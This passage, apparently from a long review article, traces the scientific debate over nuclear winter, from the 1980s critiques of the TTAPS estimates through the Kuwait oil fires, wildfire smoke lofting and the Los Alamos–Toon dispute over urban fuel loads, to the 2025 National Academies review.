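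In March 1984 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, complained that the TTAPS group had not published the detailed account of its assumptions that it had promised, and that its simple climate calculation left out feedbacks and so probably exaggerated the cold. He welcomed Covey's paper as progress on the climate, though it included no dust and had no way to remove smoke. Barrie Pittock, an Australian climate scientist and the first author of SCOPE's atmospheric volume, replied to the critics that treating the omitted processes better would not obviously reduce the effect. Malone's work supported him on smoke removal, since smoke released in July lasted far longer than normal in a more realistic model. But Maddox had also written that scientists were far from being able to calculate how severe a nuclear winter would be, and Muench and colleagues thought this almost as true several years later.

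Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, focused on rain. In *Nature* in August 1984, he asked how much soot would wash out before the smoke spread, and cited a measurement over a forest fire in which the cloud above it had lost many of its smallest particles. He also questioned how smoke could last for months when the atmosphere holds about 10,000 times as much water as the TTAPS smoke weighed, and all that water cycles through evaporation and rain in about a week. The *Reason* article repeats this simpler argument.

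The Los Alamos runs suggest that the rain falls below the smoke. Muench and colleagues simulated the clouds above burning cities and found that rain usually removed less than 5 percent of the soot in the first hours. One of the two large reviews had assumed 50 percent, and the other 30 to 50 percent. The height of the smoke was less certain. In a simulation of an intense fire on a June day in Denver, 44 percent of the smoke rose above the tropopause. With more typical air the figure was about 20 percent, and with dry air or a weaker fire most of the smoke stayed low.

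Teller also said that Covey's group had cut the TTAPS cooling estimate by a factor of 2 to 10, depending on the season. That is true only relative to the TTAPS figure for a planet without oceans. In the July simulation, the group's NCAR model produced more cooling than the 21°C that TTAPS had estimated for the middle of a continent.

At a conference that September he made the better point that the climate models used a steady average sun for the daylight hours, although more light gets through smoke at noon. Robert Cess, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, calculated the error for a moderate layer of smoke. The ground would receive 250 watts per square metre under clear skies. Under the smoke it would receive 41 with the steady sun and 55 with a moving one. But Covey's model also ignored the light that smoke scatters back to space, which cancelled about half the error.

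Teller concluded that severe climatic change was "dubious rather than robust", but he too wrote that nobody had excluded a nuclear winter.

### What Thompson and Schneider took back

The best-known challenge came from two scientists who had answered Singer in 1984. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published their new results in *Foreign Affairs*, the journal in which Sagan had set out his threshold. Their latest model let rain remove smoke and let particles clump together, and it included scattering, infrared radiation and dust. For a given amount of smoke, it produced much less cooling than earlier studies had. Subtracting the 6°C infrared effect from Thompson's earlier 23°C leaves about 17°C, and rain and clumping reduce it further. (These effects interact, so the subtraction is only a rough guide.)

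In "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" (1986), Thompson and Schneider rejected the original hypothesis's apocalyptic conclusions and the idea of a sharp threshold for nuclear winter. Ossoff (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarises their position as a "nuclear fall" that would be apocalyptic only in the absolute worst case.

The earlier runs already gave good reason to drop the threshold. Sagan's limit corresponded to about 100 Tg of smoke, but 60 Tg cooled northern land by 10°C in the Los Alamos model and 14°C in Thompson's. Sagan thought a drop of about that size would end American wheat and corn production. Dropping the threshold weakened his case for one particular size of arsenal, but it also meant that no one could promise safety just below the old limit.

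Thompson and Schneider kept the warning about food, including in countries that no weapon had hit. Crops can fail long before the ground freezes. SCOPE's scientists thought the summer monsoon, the main source of water for farming across much of the subtropics, could almost disappear. Without that rain, a country that depends on it could lose its harvest even if there were no frost.

"Autumn" was a poor word because people associate it with cool days after the harvest, while autumn temperatures in July would come before the harvest. The word also made the scientific disagreement sound larger than it was. SCOPE's summary, which Turco counted as support for nuclear winter, had described summer temperatures falling to those of "fall or early winter". The two groups disagreed about how cold it would get and how likely the worst cases were, but both described a ruined growing season.

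### From milder to harmless

Many readers took the milder estimate as a refutation. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 1986, Seitz (1986) wrote that the theory "has been laid to rest", along with the energy crisis and the population bomb. In a September 1989 newspaper article, *Nuclear winter theory gets new lease of life*, McKie called it "thoroughly debunked" but reported that scientists had taken it up again.

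Specialists did not agree on what had happened either. In May 1989 the magazine *The Scientist* published Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, about the theory's return in a less frightening form. A reader, Thomas Malone, complained that the article should have said the scientific question was already resolved, and cited a 1988 article in which Turco and Golitsyn reviewed earlier studies. Erlich then wrote that the 1988 article itself showed the question was far from settled, because the cooling depended so much on the amount of smoke.

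*Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990), published in *Science*, revised the TTAPS group's earlier estimate. *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990), in the *New York Times*, reported that the group now expected a smaller drop in temperature. The group kept the name "nuclear winter".

| Study | What the calculation included | Smoke (Tg) | Cooling of northern land |
|---|---|---|---|
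| TTAPS, 1983 | One column of air, yearly average sun | 225 | About 30°C; about 21°C mid-continent after allowing for oceans |
| Covey and colleagues, 1984 | Oceans and seasons, fixed smoke | About 140 | 25°C in July, 18°C in April, 4°C in January |
| National Research Council, 1985 | Committee review | 180 | Up to 99% of sunlight blocked |
| Thompson, 1985 | Moving smoke, no rainout | 180 | 23°C in July |
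| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | Moving smoke and rainout | 170 | 20°C in July |
| SCOPE, 1986 | International review | 50–150 | 20–40°C under dense patches; later, several degrees |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Rainout, clumping, infrared, dust | Various | Much less than earlier studies for the same smoke |
| Turco and colleagues, 1990 | Reassessment by the TTAPS authors | Various | Less than in 1983 |

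### How wrong the first estimate was

Turco had a reasonable case in 1986 on the size of the cooling. Thompson's and Malone's models gave 20 to 23°C for a July war, almost the same as the TTAPS estimate of 21°C after adjusting for the oceans. But TTAPS had used annual average sunlight, so the agreement with midsummer results is weaker support than it seems, and the infrared correction then lowered the July figure. For a summer war, the land figure of 30°C that most readers saw was probably nearly twice too large, and the ocean-adjusted figure was probably too large by a quarter or more. For a January war, the error was about fivefold. Even half the original summer cooling would still be far larger than anything farmers have experienced.

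The 1983 TTAPS study overestimated how long the deepest cold would last and underestimated how long a milder cooling could persist. In its main case, the land stayed below freezing for about three months. In later models, the deepest cold was shorter and patchier, with rain removing much of the smoke in the first week. These models also showed that sunlight could lift the remaining smoke out of reach of the rain, so a milder cooling might last for a year or more. TTAPS had attributed such prolonged cooling mainly to dust.

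The larger failing was overconfidence. TTAPS, Aleksandrov and Michael MacCracken at Livermore all calculated similar cooling in 1983, and they seemed to have confirmed one another. Muench and colleagues concluded that the agreement came mostly from shared inputs. The groups used the same or similar estimates of soot, all left out the first days of the fires, and all ended up with smoke so thick that a large error in its amount would hardly have changed the temperature.

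Every climate model started from an assumed quantity of smoke, and better modeling of winds and oceans could not make that assumption more accurate. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), a paper in *Nature*, showed that the published values for each factor in the smoke estimate allowed climate effects ranging from comparatively minor to massive. Muench and colleagues found a similar spread, with low, middle and high estimates of 0.2, 2 and 10 for the smoke's optical depth over half the Northern Hemisphere. The share of direct sunlight reaching the ground would be 82 percent at the low estimate and 0.004 percent at the high one.

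## Evidence from real fires: Kuwait in 1991, recent wildfires and bombed cities

Large fires have tested parts of the nuclear winter hypothesis, including how much soot a fire makes, how high the smoke rises, how long it stays up and how much it cools the ground. The best-known test came in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Several nuclear winter researchers had publicly predicted the effects.

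### The forecasts of January 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to burn its oil wells if a foreign coalition attacked. In Time's *The Deadly Plumes of War*, Paul Crutzen warned of "a nuclear-winter-like situation". He calculated that smoke could cover half the Northern Hemisphere and cool the ground beneath it by 5 to 10°C. *Scientists fear crop damage from Oil fire* (Roylance, 1991) reported that John Birks, who wrote the 1982 *Ambio* paper with Crutzen, expected the climate to suffer significantly only if 300 to 500 wells caught fire and burned about 2 million barrels a day. Fires of that size would put a million tons of soot (1 Tg) into the air in a month.

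Carl Sagan appeared on ABC's *Nightline* on January 22, the day the first wells began to burn. He expected effects "very similar to the explosion of the Indonesian volcano Tambora" in 1815, after which crops failed in North America and western Europe. He said this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia, as Zimmer (1992) recounts in *Discover*. Fred Singer, who had disputed nuclear winter since 1984, disagreed on the same programme. Singer expected that the smoke would rise about 900 metres and that rain would remove it within three to five days.

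Sagan explained his reasoning eight days later in *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), published in the Los Angeles Times. He expected sunlight to lift the soot, as in a nuclear winter, and thought the smoke might cover 20 to 40 percent of the hemisphere. He was more careful than he had been on television, writing that nobody could be certain of the outcome and that he did not expect the smoke to rise as high as Tambora's particles had. But he thought the danger to Asia's food was likely enough that it "should affect the war plans" of both sides. He argued that planners should consider even remote possibilities if the consequences are serious enough.

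Richard Turco calculated that much of the smoke would reach the upper troposphere. He expected it to cool the Middle East by up to about 3°C and to spread over the rest of the hemisphere in a layer too thin to notice. The main worry was that a couple of degrees of cooling over the Tibetan plateau might stop the monsoon rains, which depend on the plateau heating up in summer.

Other scientists expected much smaller effects. Richard Small, of the research firm Pacific-Sierra, thought most of the smoke would rise only about 3 kilometres. British and German teams used more complex simulations of how the smoke would spread, and predicted local cooling and a normal monsoon. Michael MacCracken's group at Livermore also expected little global effect. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, MacCracken compared the worst plausible pollution cloud to a bad day at the Los Angeles airport.

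### What the aircraft found

Most of the fires began in late February, as the Iraqi army retreated. In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, Hobbs and Radke counted 610 burning wells and other oil facilities. Two research aircraft flew through the smoke between May 16 and June 12, when about 4.6 million barrels were burning each day. That was more than twice the amount in Birks's forecast, so the forecast did not fail because too little oil burned.

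It failed partly because the oil made so little soot. The aircraft teams measured about 3,400 tons a day, or 0.1 Tg a month. This works out at roughly 0.7 kilograms of soot per barrel, whereas Birks's figures imply about 17. (A British team that flew in March had reported five times as much soot as Hobbs and Radke did, but it had counted every particle as soot, and about 40 percent of the mass was salt and sulphate.)

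The smoke also disappeared too quickly to build up. Once a steady fire has burned for a while,

soot in the air = soot added per day × average number of days aloft

Birks expected the mass of particles in the air to level off at around 1 Tg after about a month. Hobbs and Radke concluded that the particles lasted only days. If the average was five days, the air held about 0.017 Tg at any time, roughly a sixtieth of what Birks expected. Because the particles lasted such a short time, it hardly mattered whether the fires burned for ten months or for the three years some people had feared.

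Rain could reach the smoke because the smoke stayed low. The aircraft never found any above 6 kilometres, even when the smoke had travelled 1,600 kilometres in two days, and the stratosphere over the Gulf begins at about 13 kilometres. The region's lower air contains stable layers, where the temperature rises with height or barely falls, and these limit how far warm air can rise. The oil fires were not intense enough to push smoke through them. Sunlight heated the smoke at a rate of about 25°C a day around noon, which made some of it rise, but not far. The wells also brought up salty water with the oil, which left salt in the smoke. Cloud droplets formed easily on the smoke particles, and rain then washed them out, whereas the nuclear winter researchers had assumed that oily soot would repel water.

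Kuwait's smoke was paler than expected for oil smoke, but it was dark enough for a nuclear winter model. Although some of the plumes were white with salt, the combined plume absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf. Its particles absorbed 40 to 50 percent of the light they intercepted, while the TTAPS group's 1990 reassessment had assumed only 35 to 40 percent for smoke from burning cities. The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) therefore overstated the case when it gave a popular explanation of the time, that the smoke was too pale to absorb much heat.

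The ground under the smoke did cool. In Bahrain, about 400 kilometres away, May 1991 was 4°C colder than normal and the coldest May in 35 years. Zimmer reports that Kuwait was at times about 11°C below normal. One cold month could have other causes, but the cooling fits the amount of sunlight lost, and it counts against Singer's 1984 argument that smoke might not cool the ground at all. His 1991 forecast was much more accurate: he was right about the rain and the lack of a global effect, although some of the smoke rose more than six times as high as he had said.

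Satellites at times showed the smoke as far away as the North Atlantic, according to *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (Torres, Bhartia and Larko, 2014). But Hobbs and Radke judged the effects beyond the Gulf small, and the Asian monsoon arrived as usual. Tom Sullivan, a Livermore meteorologist, suspected that the smoke particles had seeded extra monsoon rain.

### Did Kuwait refute nuclear winter?

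Turco said afterwards that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant", because the fires were always going to make less than 1 percent as much smoke as a full-scale war. The Los Alamos simulations supported his point about size. In them, rain removed most of a small July injection of smoke, but much of a large one escaped, so a little smoke trapped near the ground is a poor test of what a lot of smoke would do higher up. But those simulations had been published five years before Sagan went on *Nightline*, and they gave good reason to doubt that smoke from Kuwait would avoid being removed by rain.

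The Kuwait fires were still relevant to nuclear winter. The forecasters had used scaled-down nuclear winter methods, and if the monsoon had failed, most people would have counted it in the theory's favour. The fires also provided a direct check on estimates of soot from petroleum. The 1990 reassessment assumed that about 6 percent of burning petroleum turns into soot, and that petroleum would supply about 34 percent of all the soot in a nuclear war. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6 percent for the combined plumes, and 1.6 and 2.8 percent for two burning pools of oil, which are more like the fires a war would start at refineries and storage tanks. Replacing 6 percent with 2.2 percent, the average for the two pools, cuts the total soot by about a fifth. Even if petroleum made no soot, the total would fall by only a third. The rest would come from wood, plastics and other materials in cities,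 which could not be tested in Kuwait. The oil fires also couldn't show whether a burning city would send its smoke higher than a burning well does.

The Kuwait fires refuted a forecast about oil wells and showed that one input was probably too high. They did more damage to the forecasters' credibility. Zimmer wrote that many people might now wonder whether to listen to "apocalyptic weathermen" about global warming. Turco partly blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a scientist is left with a single prediction.

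Sagan, in *The Demon-Haunted World*, later listed the forecast among his own mistakes, along with wrong guesses about Venus and Titan. He wrote that the Gulf had been pitch black at noon and 4 to 6°C colder, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and "Asia was spared". He added, "I did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations." That criticism fits his *Nightline* appearance better than his article, which did mention the uncertainty. He also left out that teams with more detailed weather models had published a forecast close to what happened. Hearing about that forecast would have served viewers better than a wider margin of error around the Tambora comparison.

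### Wildfire smoke that kept rising

A very intense forest fire can create its own thunderstorm, called a pyrocumulonimbus, which can carry smoke directly into the stratosphere. This happened on August 12, 2017, over fires in British Columbia and Washington state. Yu, Toon and colleagues estimated in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* that the storms injected 0.3 Tg of smoke at an altitude of about 12 kilometres. Some of it rose to 23 kilometres within two months, and satellites could still detect it after eight months. Brian Toon, one of the original TTAPS five, said in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that scientists had predicted this kind of rise in the 1980s but had never observed it before.

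Yu and colleagues then simulated the plume with different amounts of black carbon. With none to heat the air, the smoke drifted towards the pole and sank out of the stratosphere. With 1 percent it reached 18 kilometres, and with 5 percent it reached 25 kilometres. A value of 2 percent best matched the observed rise. The agreement is partly built in, because they chose the value to fit, but 2 percent is also close to what researchers had measured in smoke from a Californian fire in 2013. *Pyrocumulonimbus Events over British Columbia in 2017* notes that the conclusions of studies of this smoke depend strongly on the model used. The evidence that the smoke rose doesn't depend on a model, because several instruments recorded it.

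This is good evidence for lofting. Two percent of 0.3 Tg is only 0.006 Tg of black carbon, less than Kuwait's burning wells produced in two days, but it stayed up for months because it started above the rain.

The evidence on how long smoke lasts is more mixed. The smoke's lifetime in the stratosphere was about 150 days, compared with 250 in a standard model without chemical reactions. Yu and colleagues attributed the difference to reactions in sunlight that slowly destroy organic matter, which made up 98 percent of the smoke. These reactions do not directly remove black carbon, so the shorter lifetime may not apply to sootier smoke from a city. Most nuclear winter studies had also left out organic matter, assuming it would vanish quickly, but it lasted for months. Toon himself thought the cooling after a nuclear war might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted.

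Australia's fires of 2019–20 provided a larger test, putting between 0.4 and 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere by most estimates. One plume climbed to about 35 kilometres, and the smoke remained detectable through much of 2020. The fires cooled the planet by about 0.06°C within months, according to AGU's *Bushfires, not pandemic lockdowns, had biggest impact on global climate in 2020*. That figure is weak evidence that soot in the stratosphere cools the surface, because some of the cooling may have come from smoke changing clouds lower down. Modellers disagree even about whether the 2017 smoke slightly cooled or slightly warmed the planet.

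War studies typically assume about 0.05 Tg of black carbon for each weapon that burns a city, eight times as much as the 2017 fires lofted. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, assumed 150 Tg for a whole war, or 25,000 times as much. Models also predict that smoke from cities would rise to 50 kilometres or more. The wildfires therefore confirm the mechanism only for forest smoke, and only at the very bottom of the range to which people want to apply it.

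### Cities burned in the Second World War

Burned cities would be the closest test of the hypothesis. How the fires started matters little, because the smoke depends mainly on the fuel and the fire. American bombers burned 461 square kilometres of 69 Japanese cities between February and August 1945, mostly with incendiary bombs. Hiroshima and Nagasaki contributed less than 5 percent of the smoke. Firestorms also destroyed Hamburg in 1943, Darmstadt in 1944 and Dresden in 1945, although high explosives did much of the damage in Germany and the smoke was spread over years.

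In *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?*, Robock and Zambri estimated the soot by multiplying much the same four factors as the TTAPS group, plus a fifth for the share lofted into the stratosphere. For Japan, they assumed that 1.6 percent of the burned fuel became soot, 80 percent of the soot remained after rain and 50 percent of that was lofted. They got about 0.5 Tg, which they called "extremely uncertain". The estimate may be even less reliable than that suggests. Their stated fuel load of 1.6 kilograms per square metre would produce only about 0.005 Tg. Getting to 0.5 Tg takes about 160 kilograms per square metre, so the stated value is probably a slip. But 160 kilograms is a lot to assume across 461 square kilometres. The TTAPS baseline had 100 kilograms burning per square metre in city centres and 15 elsewhere, and using 15 reduces the Japanese total to about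 0.04 Tg.

Nobody measured how high the smoke went. One American crew described flying into a cloud of oily smoke that threw the aircraft up 1,500 metres in seconds, but Robock and Zambri knew of no observation of soot entering the stratosphere. Many of the fires burned at night, when no sunlight could lift the smoke, and some went out before morning.

Robock and Zambri looked for indirect traces instead. Two mountain observatories, in Chile and California, recorded sunlight about 0.1 percent below its recent average in 1944 and 0.15 percent below in 1945. The 1944 dip came before the raids on Japan, and they thought industrial pollution might explain part of it. Industry was shrinking by 1945, so they considered soot a possible cause of that year's dip. The evidence is weak because the 1945 dip was only 2 watts per square metre, while the readings varied by 10 over the sunspot cycle, about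 six times as much as the Sun's real output does.

Temperature records are no clearer. Wartime measurements at sea are unreliable, partly because sailors carried buckets of seawater indoors to read the thermometer without showing a light on deck, and the water warmed. On land, the Northern Hemisphere was about 0.2°C cooler in 1945, close to what Robock and Zambri expected from the smoke. But 1945 and 1946 were not significantly colder than the five years before, and Robock and Zambri concluded that they could not detect a cooling. They say this result is compatible with nuclear winter theory, but it is equally compatible with almost no soot having reached the stratosphere.

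The smoke from a burning city is therefore the least tested part of the chain. According to Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update*, a 2025 National Academies report found that models of how much smoke urban fires produce, and what it contains, were still inadequate.

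## The revival since 2007 and the dispute between research groups

Few scientists worked on nuclear winter in the 1990s, because the end of the Cold War made war between the superpowers seem much less likely. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) dates the revival to 2007, when several researchers from the 1980s returned to the subject because they were worried about nuclear proliferation and terrorism. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Their arsenals were tiny by American or Soviet standards, and earlier studies had mostly dealt with far larger wars.

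Supercomputers had also become more than 100 million times as powerful since the 1980s, according to Hess (2020) in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*. The Los Alamos simulations of 1986 had tracked the smoke for 40 days, but the newer climate models could track it for a decade or more, long enough to show how the oceans and sea ice would respond.

### A small war and a long cooling

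Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) imagined a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs over the other's largest population centres. Each bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb, and burned the same area, 13 square kilometres. To estimate the fuel, they assumed 11 tons of combustible material per person in rich countries and half as much in South Asia. They calculated that about 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) of soot would reach the upper air.

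In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) put this soot into a climate model. The global average temperature fell by about 1.25°C for several years and was still about 0.5°C below normal after ten. The bombs had a combined yield of 1.5 megatons, or 0.03 percent of the TTAPS baseline. The effects lasted longer than in the 1980s simulations because strong subtropical sunlight lifted the soot into the high stratosphere.

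The 1.25°C figure averages the whole planet, oceans included, while the 20 or 30°C figures from the 1980s described land in the first weeks after a war, so they are not directly comparable. The planet was only about 5°C colder than today at the depth of the last ice age. Ross notes that the early results for India and Pakistan did not amount to a nuclear winter as such, though the cooling could still do serious harm.

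A second 2007 study modelled a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found cooling at least as large as in the last ice age. Coupe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with a newer model. The global average temperature fell by more than 8°C in both models. In the newer model, soot particles could clump together, which shortened their time in the air but did not weaken the effect on the climate.

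### The famine estimates

Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, calculated what the cooling would do to crops, livestock and fisheries in six war scenarios, with between 5 and 150 Tg of soot. The smallest amount reduced the calories from the world's main crops by about 7 percent over the first five years, and the largest amount reduced them by about 90 percent at the worst point. The researchers estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

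The figure of 2 billion deaths comes from a war with 250 bombs of 100 kilotons each and 37 Tg of soot, not the original scenario of 100 Hiroshima-size bombs and 5 Tg, for which the estimate was about 255 million. *How an India-Pakistan nuclear war could start—and have global consequences* (Robock, Toon and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the larger war would kill 50 to 125 million people directly, depending on the size of the bombs. Most of the deaths in the famine study would therefore occur far from the explosions.

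Xia's group assumed that all international trade in food would stop. This would cause hunger in countries that depend on imports even if the weather stayed normal, so the cold does not account for the whole toll. They also assumed that each country would give a minimum ration to as many people as it could and nothing to the rest. People would eat half of the grain that now goes to animals, but farmers would not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses. All of these assumptions except the use of animal feed raise the estimate. The study also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and the damage from extra ultraviolet light, which lowers it.

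The totals are best read as the number of people the remaining food could not support under these rules. They also depend on the amount of soot, which the study took as given. If a war put much less soot into the stratosphere, the crop models would show a much smaller loss.

### The same war in the same climate model

Two groups have examined the original 100-bomb war scenario with the same climate model and reached opposite conclusions. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) used a version that includes the ocean, sea ice and ozone chemistry. That version's atmosphere extends to the edge of space, according to UCAR's *Regional nuclear war would have global reach*. The group placed 5 Tg of soot about 9 to 13.5 kilometres above India and Pakistan. They based the height on a simulation of the wartime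 fire in Hamburg and on a 2001 Canadian wildfire, and assumed that rain would remove only 20 percent of the soot as it rose.

In their simulations, 60 to 70 percent of the soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. The average surface temperature fell to its lowest in 1,000 years, and from the second to the fifth year, frost shortened growing seasons in farming regions by up to 40 days. The hot soot also sped up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone, which reduced the ozone over populated areas by 20 to 50 percent. The ocean lost so much heat that it kept the surface cool for more than 20 years.

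A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, objected that earlier researchers had chosen the height of the soot in their models. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball and the fire to calculate how high the soot would rise. In the simulation, the war produced about 3.7 Tg of soot in total, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, and rain removed most of it in the first two months. Significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years and were much smaller than in the earlier studies. The team concluded that such a war was highly unlikely to cause major global cooling.

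| | Mills and colleagues, 2014 | Reisner and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Target used for the fuel estimate | Dense Indian and Pakistani cities | A suburb of Atlanta |
| Fuel (kg per m²) | 126–945 for the top 50 targets | About 9 across the simulated area |
| Type of fire | Firestorm, assumed | Large merged fire, simulated for 40 minutes |
| Soot (Tg) | 5 | 3.7 |
| Height of the soot | 9–13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
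| Time for soot to fall to 37% | 8.7 years | 4.2 years |

The Los Alamos team also ran the model with 5 Tg of soot placed high in the atmosphere, as Mills's group had done, and got cooling similar to that in earlier studies. This result ruled out the climate model as the source of the disagreement. The groups differ about what happens in the first hours, when a city burns and its smoke rises.

The soot totals of 5 and 3.7 Tg are close only by coincidence. Mills's group used an estimate that assumed a lot of fuel, a small percentage of which becomes soot. The Los Alamos team had little fuel but assumed that all the carbon in whatever burned would become soot, to get an upper limit. They later said that this overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. With that correction, their fires would produce only 0.04 to 0.4 Tg, at least 13 times less than Mills's 5 Tg, even before accounting for any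 difference in how high the soot rises.

### How much is there to burn?

Surveys of buildings offer a rough check on both fuel estimates. If rain removes a fifth of the soot, the 100 bombs must each produce about 62,500 tons for 5 Tg to stay in the air. For Japanese cities, Robock and Zambri used a figure of 1.6 percent for the share of burned fuel that becomes soot. At that rate, each bomb has to burn 3.9 million tons of fuel, or 300 kilograms per square metre of ground over 13 square kilometres.

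The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, includes a survey of 35 residential buildings in the Indian city of Kanpur. On average they held 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor, counting the structure and contents. Such housing would have to be ten storeys high, with no gaps for streets, to reach 300 kilograms per square metre of ground. Shops, warehouses and vehicles would add fuel, and one storeroom in the survey held 134 kilograms per square metre. The survey covered only one city, in 1991 and 1992, so it is not conclusive, but it suggests that the 5 Tg estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

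The Los Alamos simulation's figure of about 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre of ground looks too low for a city. The same review gives an average of 14 to 21 kilograms for American cities as a whole. It also casts doubt on assigning a fixed amount of fuel to each resident. In Washington, DC, fuel per person ranged from 3.2 to 37.9 tons across ten types of land use, so a bomb's exact target could change the amount of smoke several-fold.

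### The exchange of 2019

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos study in 2019, pointing out that the fuel in its simulation was too sparse for a firestorm. Under a standard rule based on the fires of the Second World War, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings in the area on fire at once, and little wind. They also objected that the simulation used a dry atmosphere and covered only 40 minutes, although wartime city fires had burned for hours.

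Dry air makes it much harder for smoke to reach the stratosphere. Rising dry air cools by about 10°C per kilometre, while the air around it typically gets colder by about 6°C per kilometre. A smoke plume therefore loses about 4°C of its extra warmth with every kilometre, and would have to start about 60°C warmer than its surroundings to climb 15 kilometres. Because the plume also mixes with cooler air, it would have to start even warmer than that. In moist air, water vapour condenses as the plume rises and releases heat, which keeps it rising.

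Reisner, Koo and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) that their simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of moisture needed more research. They maintained that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because concrete buildings dominate there. According to Hess, they expected the blast to knock such buildings into rubble, which would smoulder for lack of oxygen. They defended the simulation's short duration by arguing that paper and other light materials burn first and produce most of the soot that can reach high altitudes, while furniture and heavier materials burn later, in a weaker fire.

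They also ran new simulations with more fuel. Raising the fuel load from 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre only doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 kilograms increased the soot about sixfold. Much of the extra fuel added little soot because the fire used up the available oxygen. If this is right, Toon's method of multiplying the fuel by a constant will overestimate the smoke most in the densest districts, which contribute most to his total. But the result comes from a single fire model that did not include the detailed chemistry of burning.

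The critics were right about moisture. Later simulations that the National Academies reviewed show that condensation can raise a smoke plume several kilometres higher than it would rise in completely dry air. The 2018 study therefore can't show that soot from a strong city fire would stay low. But moist air also produces rain, and the Los Alamos team argued that rain might remove more of the soot than the 20 percent Mills's group had assumed.

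Both groups can cite a real city as evidence about firestorms. Hiroshima, where most buildings were wooden, had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not, and its fire covered only about a quarter of the area that Hiroshima's did, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn. Hess reports that Reisner's later simulations did not produce a firestorm in Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton bomb.

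### The Livermore study

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other main American weapons design laboratory, published its own analysis in 2020. Wagman and colleagues varied the fuel, moisture and wind in a detailed model of a single fire plume, then put the resulting smoke into a global climate model. When the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate hardly changed. When they burned 160 kilograms per square metre in conditions like those of historical firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface.

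The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in some previous studies. The results therefore fall between those of the other two groups and help explain the difference between them. The Livermore model produced roughly the Los Alamos result when given roughly the Los Alamos amount of fuel, and a real but shorter cooling when given a fuel load towards the lower end of Toon's range. The size of the cooling remained very uncertain because it depended on the composition of the smoke and how the model represented soot particles.

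Some studies of nuclear war have treated all the smoke in the stratosphere as pure black carbon, which makes it rise very fast and very high. The National Academies contrast this with the smoke from Australia's 2019–20 fires, whose rise a model reproduced by assuming only about 2.5 percent black carbon. City smoke is probably darker than forest smoke, but nobody knows by how much. The climate model behind several of the studies that predict severe effects may err in the other direction by removing soot too quickly, because it moves air out of many parts of the stratosphere faster than observations suggest.

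### The National Academies review

The National Academies published their review on June 25, 2025. The review committee had access to classified information for one phase of its work, on the computer modelling of smoke, but did no modelling of its own. It set out four hypothetical wars for future researchers to use as starting points.

| War | Warheads | Number aimed in or near urban areas |
|---|---|---|
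| Large exchange between major powers | 2,000 | 400 |
| Moderate exchange between major powers | 400 | 180 |
| Regional war | 150 | 20 |
| Single detonation | 1 | 0 |

The regional war differs greatly from the one Mills and Reisner studied, in which all 100 bombs hit population centres. If each of the 20 urban warheads put 0.05 Tg of soot into the upper air, the rate in Mills's study, the total would be 1 Tg instead of 5, with no change to the assumptions about fire. The National Academies expected most warheads to be aimed at military targets, because destroying the enemy's weapons would limit further attacks. They gave no probability for any of the wars, and said the number of warheads could be more than double or less than half what they assumed. A government that wanted to punish its enemy could also aim at cities.

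The committee followed the sequence from the choice of targets to fires, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society, and found that each step adds to the total uncertainty. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about fires and their emissions, or about how ecosystems and people would respond. The National Academies therefore gave no specific temperature drop or death toll for any of the four wars.

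This decision was defensible for a committee without its own models, but it leaves officials with little idea of the range they should plan for. Even a wide range is useful, because a government could compare its plans against both ends. The Livermore simulations show that some plausible inputs lead to almost no global effect and others to years of cooling. Hess went further and argued that, with so many lives at stake, advocates of disarmament should assume the worst case until scientists resolve the problem, which is a decision rule like the one Sagan used in *Parade*.

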